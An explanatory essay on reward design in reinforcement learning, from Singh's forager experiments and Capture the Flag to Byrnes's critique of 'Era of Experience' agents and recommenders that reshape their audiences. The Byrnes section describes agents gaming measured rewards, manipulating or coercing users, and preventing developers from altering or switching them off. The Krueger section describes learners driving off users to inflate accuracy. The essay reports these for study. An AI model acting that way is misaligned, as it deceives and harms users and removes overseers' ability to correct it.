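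The agents used Q-learning. Their reward could depend on hunger and on the state of the two boxes, but not on the agent's location. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions of this kind. In one version of the experiment, the boxes supplied food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The search found these rewards for the second version:

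| Situation | Best reward | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best reward function, a hungry agent receives 0.04 more when a box is half-open than in any other situation, which is in effect a small reward for opening boxes. When food was available throughout, the search produced a larger reward for opening them, of 0.1 or 0.2.

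During the half of life without food, the fitness-based reward is −0.01 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated value of every action approaches −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so the agent develops no lasting preference for going to the boxes. Agents given the best reward function found by search spent this time running between the boxes and opening them, so they already knew the route when food appeared.

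Running between the boxes is also the better way to feed. An open box closes after ten steps on average, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time than agents with the best one did, but they didn't stop to eat.

Part of the advantage of the reward found by search comes from exploration. The agent's estimates of each action's value start near zero, so a small penalty for hunger makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, and it explores. A fitness-based reward that gave zero for hunger did much worse than one that gave a small penalty. The two express the same goal, since subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

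The 2009 experiment used the same grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating added to fitness and drinking did not, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but rewarded this so heavily that the agents ate less. Holland had to give his agent a reservoir for water, whereas this search produced a thirst penalty using a fitness score that counted only food.

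### A worm that moves

The second experiment uses a smaller grid of 3 by 3 cells, in which walls separate three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent cannot see a worm until it reaches the worm's cell.

This agent models its world by counting how often each action in each state has led to each next state and treating the frequencies as probabilities. It uses the model to replan the best course of action at every step. It wrongly treats its current observation as a complete description of the situation. The observation omits which corridors the agent has checked since its last meal, and the worm cannot be in any of those.

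Each candidate reward combined a payment for eating with a payment for doing something the agent had not done lately:

$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\right)$$

Here φ_F is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The weights β_F and β_c determine how much each payment counts. Singh and colleagues averaged the results over 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps:

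| Reward | β_F | β_c | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Under the best reward function, even repeating an action from two steps earlier earns 0.49, more than three times the reward for eating a worm. The reward for eating still matters, since without it the agent's only reason to eat a worm would be that it had not done so recently.

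The fitness-based agent fails because of how its model handles a worm that has gone. Before the first meal, the agent expects no reward from any plan, so it moves at random. Suppose it then finds a worm on its first visit to the end of the top corridor. The model now predicts a worm there with probability 1. The agent returns, finds nothing, and lowers the estimate to 1/2, then to 1/3. After 99 failures the estimate is 1/100, still above zero. The estimate for the other two corridors is zero, either because the agent found nothing there or because the model predicts that an untried action changes nothing. The agent therefore keeps going back to the top corridor, while the worm is in one of the others and will stay there until the agent eats it.

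Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same experiment for 200,000 steps, but the fitness-based agent still ate fewer than two worms on average. A random agent finds a worm about every 165 steps because it has no faulty model to follow. The agent with the best reward has the same faulty model as the fitness-based one, but it gets less reward for returning to the empty corridor than for visiting one it hasn't visited recently. In the longer runs, it ate about 65% as many worms as an agent that remembered where it had already looked.

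### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

The agent that kept track of its earlier searches did best when rewarded only for eating worms. To see how the benefit of a different reward depends on the agent's limits, Sorg and colleagues made the worm visible and restricted how many steps ahead the agent could plan. Reaching a worm in this world never requires planning more than eight steps ahead. An agent that plans no steps ahead acts at random whatever its reward, and one that plans eight steps ahead does best with reward for eating alone. Rewarding neglected actions helped agents between these extremes, and sometimes improved their performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

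Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, had reached a similar conclusion about evolution. They ask why people want anything besides descendants. In their model, an animal meets a single option, such as food that a rival is guarding. If the animal takes the food, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it walks away, with probability q. It doesn't know these probabilities, so it relies on an estimate δ of the difference p − q. If reproductive success has a utility of 1 and taking the food has a utility y of its own, the animal takes the food when

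$$y + \delta > 0$$

The best rule for reproduction is to take the food when p − q is above zero. If δ is always accurate, y should be zero, and any liking for food as such does harm. If the animal instead always underestimates the benefit of eating by 0.1, then with y at zero it refuses food whenever δ is between −0.1 and 0, although eating would help. Setting y to 0.1 corrects the error exactly, but with y at 0.3 the animal takes food that lowers its chances of reproducing by up to 0.2.

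Real errors are less regular than this one, but Samuelson and Swinkels show that, apart from coincidences, y should be zero only if the animal processes information perfectly. They argue that evolution adjusts the animal's tastes rather than improving its estimate because a mutation can easily make it like carrots a little more, while building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body is vastly harder. The animal can't learn the connection for itself either, because finding out by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births would take too long.

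A taste should therefore cover only the part of an action's value that the animal doesn't already understand. An animal that likes sex and knows how courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship. This is a mathematical argument about what selection would favour, not a measurement of any actual animal's errors. Still, it explains the odd result with the worms rather well, since a reward for neglected actions helps an agent that cannot work out for itself why it should look elsewhere.

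### Why shaping rewards cannot do the same work

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can go wrong. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, describes a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because it received a bonus for heading towards its destination but no matching penalty for heading away.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to every state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Moving towards a better state then earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over an endless path, everything cancels except the starting term:

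$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy under the original reward is still the best.

This guarantee is a problem for the worm-eating agent. The bonus cancels out no matter how the world works, so it also cancels out in the agent's faulty model. An agent that plans completely with that model would make the same plans with or without the bonus and keep returning to the empty corridor. Rewarding neglected actions gets the agent out of the corridor because it changes which policy is best.

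The box-opening agents used Q-learning, and for them a potential-based bonus has a different weakness, which is that its effect can fade with experience. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that adding such a bonus is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, which experience gradually replaces. Niekum (2010) writes in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that the bonus can be "learned away". A bonus for opening boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps without food to be useful in the second half of life.

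Shaping can help an agent whose only limit is that it doesn't plan far enough ahead. If planning stops after d steps, the cancellation leaves γᵈΦ(s_d), the discounted potential of the last state considered. This works like the score that Samuel's program gave to the board at the end of each line of play. Sorg found that rewards tuned by his own algorithm did better than such scores in tests with several planning methods and environments, including the board game Othello.

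### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

One explanation of why Harlow's monkeys took puzzles apart was that exploring becomes attractive because it has led to food in the past. Singh and colleagues argue against this, noting that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a connection, and that exploration stays appealing even when nothing follows it, whereas learned rewards usually fade.

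Singh and colleagues propose instead that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself because it tended to bring benefits later. In both experiments, a single search produced a reward for eating and a reward for something that looks like play or curiosity, and nothing in the reward values identifies one of them as intrinsic. They conclude that the two differ only in degree. Eating leads to reproductive success more directly than play does, but both are rewarding because they predict it.

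This seems to be the right account of where the rewards come from, but the distinction is still useful for describing behaviour, since one can remove the food and see which behaviour continues. Agents with the best reward opened boxes for 10,000 steps without a meal, while the fitness-based reward gave agents no lasting reason to open them.

The experiments are weaker evidence about real curiosity because Singh and colleagues included a reward for neglected actions among the candidates, expecting systematic exploration to help. The search determined only how much weight that reward received.

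### When the learner or the world changes

The search was also small, and Singh and colleagues say they were looking for good reward functions, not the true optimum. Niekum reused the food-and-water world but replaced the fixed list of candidates with genetic programming, which evolves small programs by varying and selecting them. In early results, this produced a better reward from the same two facts, hunger and thirst. Letting the reward also depend on the agent's position produced a slightly better one still.

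A more serious worry is that a reward fitted to one set of environments may fail in another. Sorg and colleagues made a small test of this with two worlds that each contained one spot the agent could not model correctly. In the first, the spot was a dark room whose two cells looked identical. With the true goal as its reward, the agent went in and out on the same side, expecting to emerge on the other. In the second, it was a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. The search found a reward for each world, and both rewards penalised the agent for being where its predictions were poor. They worked almost as well when exchanged:

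| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| True goal | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Found for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Found for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |

The exchange probably worked because these rewards depend on the agent's prediction errors, and the agent was the same in both worlds. Both worlds also had a way around the difficult spot. A world with food only inside the dark room would have been a harder test.

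Sorg found much greater sensitivity when he changed only the length of the agent's life. In this world, a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish 1, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured worms and penalised fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences, because the agent would have had too little time left to benefit from fishing. At 26,000 steps, the best reward instead favoured fish and penalised worms.

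An agent with the reward function found for 25,000-step lifetimes would keep eating worms however long it lived. At 0.04 per step, it could collect at most 2,000 in 50,000 steps. An agent with the reward function found for 26,000-step lifetimes overtakes it at about 26,000 steps, which implies fishing earns roughly 0.07 per step once learned. The second agent would then collect about 2,800 in total over 50,000 steps.

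In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how changing the learner affects which rewards work well. They modified the world with food and water and compared 5,196 reward functions while varying the discount factor, the learning rate and the learning algorithm. Some rewards that worked well in one setting worked badly in another, and the rankings of the rewards in different settings were largely uncorrelated. The optimal reward can depend on the learner because the agent A appears in its formula, but the formula doesn't show how large the effect will be. A published reward may therefore work badly when reused with a newer algorithm.

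People who design rewards by hand face the same difficulty. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for this world. 68% of the experts fitted the reward too closely to their algorithm or settings. A more basic problem was that 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended, even though the world was very small. Experts tended to rate how good each situation was by itself, whereas a learning algorithm adds the ratings up.

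Suppose a designer gives −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for having just eaten. A drink prevents thirst for exactly ten steps, and the food is six steps from the water. An agent that stays by the water and drinks when thirsty earns 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 every 11 steps. An agent that drinks, walks to the food, eats four times and walks back thirsty earns 0.5 + 3 + 4 − 6 = 1.5 every 17 steps. Although the ratings look sensible, the best policy is to stay by the water and never eat.

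## Capture the Flag players that tuned their own rewards

In the forager experiments, each reward function stayed fixed for a whole lifetime, and the worms never got better at hiding. For DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents, both the rewards and the opponents changed while the agents learned. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 of these agents together and described the work in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). *Science* published it in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*.

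### Thirteen events

The game is a modified version of the first-person game *Quake III Arena*. A team scores a capture by bringing the other team's flag to its own base while its own flag is there. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and reappear at their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw the screen at 84 by 84 pixels and chose one of 540 combinations of movements 15 times a second. The maps varied from game to game.

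An agent therefore makes 4,500 decisions in a game but sees only one result. Agents rewarded only for that result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, learned nothing. Discounting was probably part of the reason, because with the reported discount factor of 0.99, a win is worth about a ten-thousandth of its full value one minute before the game ends.

The game also registers 13 kinds of event, and each agent had its own table of weights for turning them into an internal reward:

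$$r_t = \mathbf{w}(\rho_t)$$

Here ρ_t is the event at step t and **w** is the table. *Quake*'s standard points could serve as this table. A player gets 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 when a teammate captures it, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying the flag, and 1 each for tagging any other opponent, picking up the opponents' flag or returning their own team's flag. The other seven events, such as being tagged or losing a flag to the opponents, earn 0 points.

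The agents started with random weights between 0.1 and 10 in size, but the researchers chose the signs, making events that help the team positive and events that hurt it negative. Later changes only made a weight 20% larger or smaller, so the search could change how much a tag was worth but not whether it was good or bad. Samuel had made the same kind of decision when he fixed the sign of the piece advantage in his checkers program.

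The agents learned from rewards for the 13 events, and those trained only on the match result made no progress. *Capture the Flag* (2019), an account on DeepMind's website, says the agents had to learn everything from one signal per match, whether their team won, but that is true only of the process that adjusted the reward weights.

### Copying the winners

The method for adjusting the weights is *population-based training*, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, had introduced for tuning *hyperparameters*. These are settings, such as the size of each learning step, that a programmer normally chooses before training starts. For Capture the Flag, it worked as follows:

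1. The program picks an agent at random and adds three more to make two teams of two. It favours agents of similar strength, so one with an 80% chance of beating the first agent is only about a fifth as likely to join as an equal.
2. The agents play, and each one learns from its own internal reward. The result also updates their *Elo ratings*, a measure of strength from chess that predicts how often one player will beat another.
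3. From time to time, the program compares an agent with another one drawn at random. If the first is clearly weaker, it copies the other's neural network, its reward weights and its hyperparameters.
4. Each copied setting then has a 5% chance of changing by 20% in either direction. Four increases in a row would roughly double a reward weight.
5. The agent plays 1,000 games before its settings can change again.

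The preprint is unclear about what counts as "clearly weaker". It gives the threshold as a win probability below 70%, which would make an agent copy an equally strong one, since equals win half their games. IEEE Spectrum took it to mean that the weaker agent's chance of winning is less than 70% of the other's, or below about 41%.

The whole procedure pursues two objectives, one inside the other:

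$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\Big], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{P}\big(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins} \mid \mathbf{w}_p, \phi_p\big)$$

In the inner loop, agent p learns a policy that maximizes its reward under its current reward weights **w**_p. The outer loop copies and perturbs these weights and the hyperparameters φ_p to find ones whose policy wins. Reward and winning are both averaged over maps, teammates and opponents. The search for the foragers' optimal reward function had the same two levels, but it started a new learner for each candidate reward. In Capture the Flag, an agent that copies another also inherits what that agent has learned and continues learning from there.

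This lets a reward be useful at one stage of training and then be replaced by another reward. The 2017 paper illustrates the benefit with a small example. The aim is to raise a score of 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9, but a learner can work on only one of the two numbers at a time. A learner that works only on x, or only on y, ends at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39, while one that switches between them can reach 1.2.

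The Capture the Flag agents' reward weights changed in a similar way. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. A large pickup reward makes sense for a beginner, who rarely gets the flag home. Even if the capture comes half a minute later, discounting reduces its reward of, say, 6 to about 0.07 at the moment of the pickup.

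Copying is greedy because it compares agents by how well they play now. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains how this can lower the final result. Good hand-written schedules often keep the learning steps large for much of training, whereas population-based training tends to give up the long-term benefit of large steps for quicker gains. Selection could discard a reward whose benefits come late in the same way, and it can also favour side effects that nobody intended.

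### What the evolved rewards added

Forty people with experience of such games played with and against the trained agents in a tournament. On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. The agents reacted faster than people, so the researchers later trained some with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. The strongest human players won 21% of their games against the delayed agents, and intermediate players won 12%.

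To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers also trained agents without some of them. One test measured how many flags two copies of an agent could bring home when there were no opponents:

| Trained with | Reward | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | *Quake* points | 9 |
| Population | *Quake* points | 14 |
| Population | Evolved weights | 23 |
| Population, network with two timescales | Evolved weights | 37 |

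The middle two rows differ only in the reward, and the evolved weights raised the total from 14 to 23. The last row adds a network that handles fast and slow changes separately, which helped even more.

It's less clear that evolving the weights caused the whole improvement. The evolved tables started with a reward or penalty for all 13 events, while *Quake*'s points ignore seven of them. None of the comparisons kept the random starting tables fixed, so some of the gain may have come from counting more events. The test also had no opponents, so it provides little evidence about the weights for tagging and defence.

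### Beating opponents who are also learning

These agents tune their rewards toward winning, and they cannot change what counts as a win by adjusting the reward weights. But how often an agent wins depends on its opponents, and a route that avoids the current defenders may lead straight into later ones. *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* notes that there are few guarantees that learning will converge when several agents learn in the same environment.

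Midway through training, agents commonly followed a teammate who carried the flag, but this behaviour later mostly disappeared. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the decline to agents learning to divide the work better, so changes in teammates can also make a tactic obsolete.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why beating the present population need not mean progress. Suppose that 80% of a population plays one strategy and 10% plays each of the others. A win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. Paper then averages 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 in a population that mostly plays rock. The other averages are:

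| Most of the population plays | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Paper | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Scissors | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

If the weaker players copy the best strategy each week, a population playing rock switches to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Each new strategy scores 0.85 against the one it replaced, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Someone who rated each strategy only against the one before it would add about 300 points a week, and after three weeks would rate rock about 900 points higher than at the start.

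The average win rate in training doesn't reveal this problem. Every win for one agent is a loss for another, so the population's average stays at one half whether its members are improving, getting worse or cycling through the same strategies.

Researchers therefore need opponents that stay the same. Jaderberg and colleagues saved copies of their agents throughout training and had them play against scripted bots, people and agents trained by other methods, on maps not used in training. With one bot's rating fixed at 1,000, their agents rose from about 500, the level of random play, to nearly 1,600. They passed the average human player after about 100,000 games and strong human players after about 180,000. This is good evidence of real progress because neither the bots nor the human players were part of the population that the agents had adapted to.

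The choice of fixed opponents still matters. A test against rock alone would make paper look perfect and scissors hopeless. A panel with equal numbers of all three would correctly show no progress, because every strategy scores 0.5 against it. Elo ratings can also hide a cycle, because they give each player a single number. Rock, paper and scissors would all have the same rating, which predicts an even contest between paper and rock, although paper always wins. A table of results for each pair of players would show the cycle.

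Another check is to let someone search for a weakness. Two professional games testers practised against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map. After six hours, they could win consistently by learning the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. The agents' average results over many maps had therefore hidden how exploitable their routes were on a single map. DeepMind later built this kind of search into the training of its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, by including past players and specialised "exploiters" among the opponents.

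### Learning the learning rule

In Capture the Flag, people wrote the rule by which an agent learns from its reward, and the search adjusted the reward and a few settings. Later work searches for the rule itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) searched for both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction. Value functions and temporal-difference learning, which people developed over decades, are two of many possibilities in such a search.

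*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a large scale, using the experience of a population of agents in many environments. The discovered rule beat existing hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. A reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), reports that the rule also worked in games it had not been developed on, such as NetHack, and that a version developed on more varied environments did even better.

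The rule makes agents predict quantities that nobody had specified. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions contain information about large upcoming rewards and about how varied the agent's choices will be. The code doesn't define what the predictions mean, so researchers have to study trained agents to find out. The game's score still defines success, so the method makes some of the agent's estimates more implicit, but not its objective. It is also unclear which way of searching for such rules is best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a severe lack of comparisons between them in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

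### Rewards from measurements, steered by a user

Outside games, there is usually no final score. David Silver, who worked on both the Capture the Flag agents and the discovered learning rule, and Richard Sutton proposed an alternative in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience instead of from human text. Rewards would come from measurable quantities in the world, such as costs, exam results, energy use or heart rate.

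A single measurement would make a poor objective for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines several according to what the user wants. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who asks to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would gradually correct how the network combines the measurements. A small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

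This is close to the design of the Capture the Flag agents, with the measurements in place of the 13 events, the network in place of the table of weights, and the user's satisfaction in place of winning. But the agents had no access to the scoreboard, so they could influence the result of a game only by playing it, whereas an assistant can influence what its user says and feels. The outer loop also used hundreds of thousands of games, far more than any user could give an opinion on.

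### Byrnes's objections

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but argues that the proposed rewards would make it dangerous. Byrnes works full-time on how to give such agents acceptable motives.

His simplest objection is that a capable agent could raise the measurements without doing what the user wanted. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish might bribe the examiner, or start by acquiring as much money as it could in case that proved useful. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user into giving good feedback.

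Silver had discussed a similar danger on a podcast, using the thought experiment of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible. He suggested that a system that responds to human distress would change its goal once the paperclips began to upset people, but said he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that changing how measurements are combined into a reward helps only if some of the combinations are safe. He describes a "100-dimensional snake pit", in which a system can weight a hundred measurements in any way but every weighting leads to dangerous behaviour.

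That conclusion assumes that every weighting is dangerous, which Byrnes supports with examples, not a proof. The examples are convincing for an agent that can plan years ahead and overpower its user, but most of them fail for a fitness app that can only send messages, where feedback from an annoyed user might well be enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about what happens as agents become more capable.

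Developers now train an agent, see what it does wrong, alter the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable systems. He thinks it will stop working when an agent can foresee that its developers will switch it off or alter it, and plans around them. A commenter on his post suggested that developers may have to solve the problem of gamed rewards anyway before AI can become extremely capable, which would make the danger smaller than Byrnes thinks. Byrnes answers that trial and correction can remove the visible cheating without solving the underlying problem.

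Even a good reward function might not be enough, because an agent chooses between plans using its learned value function. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they expect addiction to be bad, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some people who are already addicted take medicine that blocks the reward. An agent might similarly prevent its developers from changing what it wants, or change its own reward function. The reward could correct the agent's value estimates only after the agent had carried out such a plan.

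Sutton replied to the post on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. Byrnes wants anyone who proposes such an agent to write its reward function in something close to code, so that others can look for ways it might go wrong. Plain-language goals such as "support human well-being" don't specify the reward function, which is the difficult part. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that this is why gamed rewards would become a serious problem again in such agents. In December 2025, he published a post titled "We need a field of Reward Function Design". Experts wrote faulty rewards for a tiny world of food and water, which gives some support to his view that the subject needs more study.

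Byrnes also thinks a solution probably exists, because most people care about others for their own sake, which he attributes to rewards built into the human brain. Nobody knows how the brain computes these rewards. He suspects they depend partly on what a person is thinking or planning, which a heart-rate monitor or a Spanish exam can't measure.

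## Recommenders and chatbots that can change their users

Byrnes worries about agents that would manipulate their users by planning ahead, but a much simpler system can change its users without planning. For example, a news site's recommender may only have to predict which article each visitor will click. Its accuracy can rise because it learns more about the visitors, but also because unpredictable visitors stop coming or those who stay develop simpler tastes.

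Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study changes of this second kind, in which a learning system's behaviour alters the inputs it later receives. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes its own predictions false by prompting drivers to brake. But nobody asked the recommender to get rid of its difficult readers, and whether training rewards it for doing so can depend on a part of the procedure that seems unrelated to the goal.

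### An easier audience

Suppose a site has 50 sports fans and 50 general readers, who each visit once a day. The recommender puts one article at the top of the page and succeeds if the visitor clicks it. Fans click a sports article 90% of the time. General readers click a politics article 55% of the time and a sports article 45% of the time. General readers who are shown politics keep returning, but each day a fifth of those shown sports leave for good.

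One recommender shows each visitor the likeliest article, and another shows everyone sport:

| Day | Accuracy, likeliest article | Accuracy, sport for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 72.5% | 84.7% |

By day 10, the second recommender has only about 57 visitors left and predicts 48 clicks correctly, against 72.5 for the first. The second still scores higher because the score is a rate. If the site counted correct predictions instead, the second recommender would score lower every day.

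A learner that adjusts itself after each click just to reduce the error on that click will show politics to general readers, because 55% is better than 45%. Suppose the company trains many copies, each with its own audience, and every ten days replaces the least accurate copies with duplicates of the most accurate. A copy that happened to show everyone sport would spread, even though the company still measures accuracy the same way.

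In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to drive readers away is *present* in both cases, because doing so would raise the score. It is *hidden* from the first learner, which would not learn the behaviour however long it trained. Adding the outer loop *reveals* the incentive. Even then, a learner may fail to act on it because there is too little data or other improvements are easier to find.

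### Giving up reward now to get more later

Krueger and colleagues built two tests to check whether a training procedure reveals incentives of this kind. The tests are simple enough that a learner should act on any incentive it can detect. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one of them removes all the variation from the other on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error, but if each number normally has a variance of 1, the expected total error still falls from 2 per step to about 1.25.

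The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore gets −½ per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which should make the agent maximize only the present reward and so defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because the agent gives up present reward to improve its own future situation, as the recommender does when it drives readers away.

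Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Learners often failed when they were inside population-based training, the method that tuned the Capture the Flag agents' rewards by having weak agents copy strong ones. Larger populations and more frequent copying made failure more common.

One reason is that the outer loop compares learners after several steps, when earlier sacrifices have had time to raise later rewards. But some populations failed even when copying took place after every step, so there must be another reason. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to receive the higher rewards.

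The experimenters tested this with a Q-learning agent that had no outer loop. When an agent mostly repeats its previous action, cooperation is usually followed by a reward of 0 and defection by −½, so cooperation can look at least as good. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the experimenters fixed the first state and gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. The result shows that a discount factor of zero can't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

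### The simulated news site

The larger experiment has ten types of user and ten types of article. When the recommender shows article type ŷ to a user of type x, two quantities change:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + 0.003$$

Here g is loyalty, which determines how often users of that type visit, and W is their interest in that type of article. The program then rescales each user type's interests, so a gain for one type of article is a relative loss for the others. The equations make every recommender in this simulation change its audience to some extent. The experiment tests whether an outer loop that selects for accuracy makes the change larger.

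Recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner, and their users' interests moved faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps a single type typically made up the whole audience. Greater accuracy might by itself cause more change in the audience, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop had caused more change, but below that they had caused less, perhaps because a weak recommender cannot yet exploit the incentive.

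Krueger and colleagues call their model an extremely crude representation of reality, and the result held only when the audience started out fairly evenly mixed and changed faster than individual tastes. The simulation is good evidence that an outer loop *can* reward changing the audience, but it can't show how often this happens on real sites.

They also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, in which each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates still gives up ½, but another learner collects the benefit, so cooperating no longer makes the first learner more likely to be copied. In the two small tests, this reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary learners, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

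On the simulated news site, swapping had no clear effect on how the audience changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the audiences drift apart, and a recommender that suits one no longer suits the next. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, which would be hard to arrange on a social network, where people in different groups read each other's posts.

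### What engagement ranking favours

Companies run something like this outer loop themselves. In an A/B test, they show different groups of users competing versions of a ranking and keep the version that does best. If the test measures how much people use the site over several weeks, it can favour a version that changes its users, even when every version was built only to predict clicks. Outsiders can rarely observe this selection, but they can study what the resulting ranking shows people.

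Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this for Twitter, now X. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The ranking relied on predictions of engagement, such as whether the user would reply, repost or linger. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

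The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Readers wanted to see tweets like the ranked ones very slightly more overall (by 0.06), but less when the tweets were political (by 0.18). Yet in Twitter's internal tests, the ranking had made people spend more time on the site.

Asking people what they want only partly helped. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. They had only about 20 tweets per person to reorder, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better, perhaps by finding civil posts from the other side.

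Other experiments also point to a gap between engagement and what people value. According to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), people whose feeds contained less toxic content spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, so a system rewarded for time spent would gain from showing toxic content. Northwestern's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that people enjoyed the platform as much as before when its ranking gave less weight to extreme and very frequent posters. The two results are consistent if people don't especially enjoy the toxic posts that keep them scrolling. Ziv Epstein, whose 2026 study of feeds is covered in Stanford (2026), attributes the preference for engagement to how easy it is to measure.

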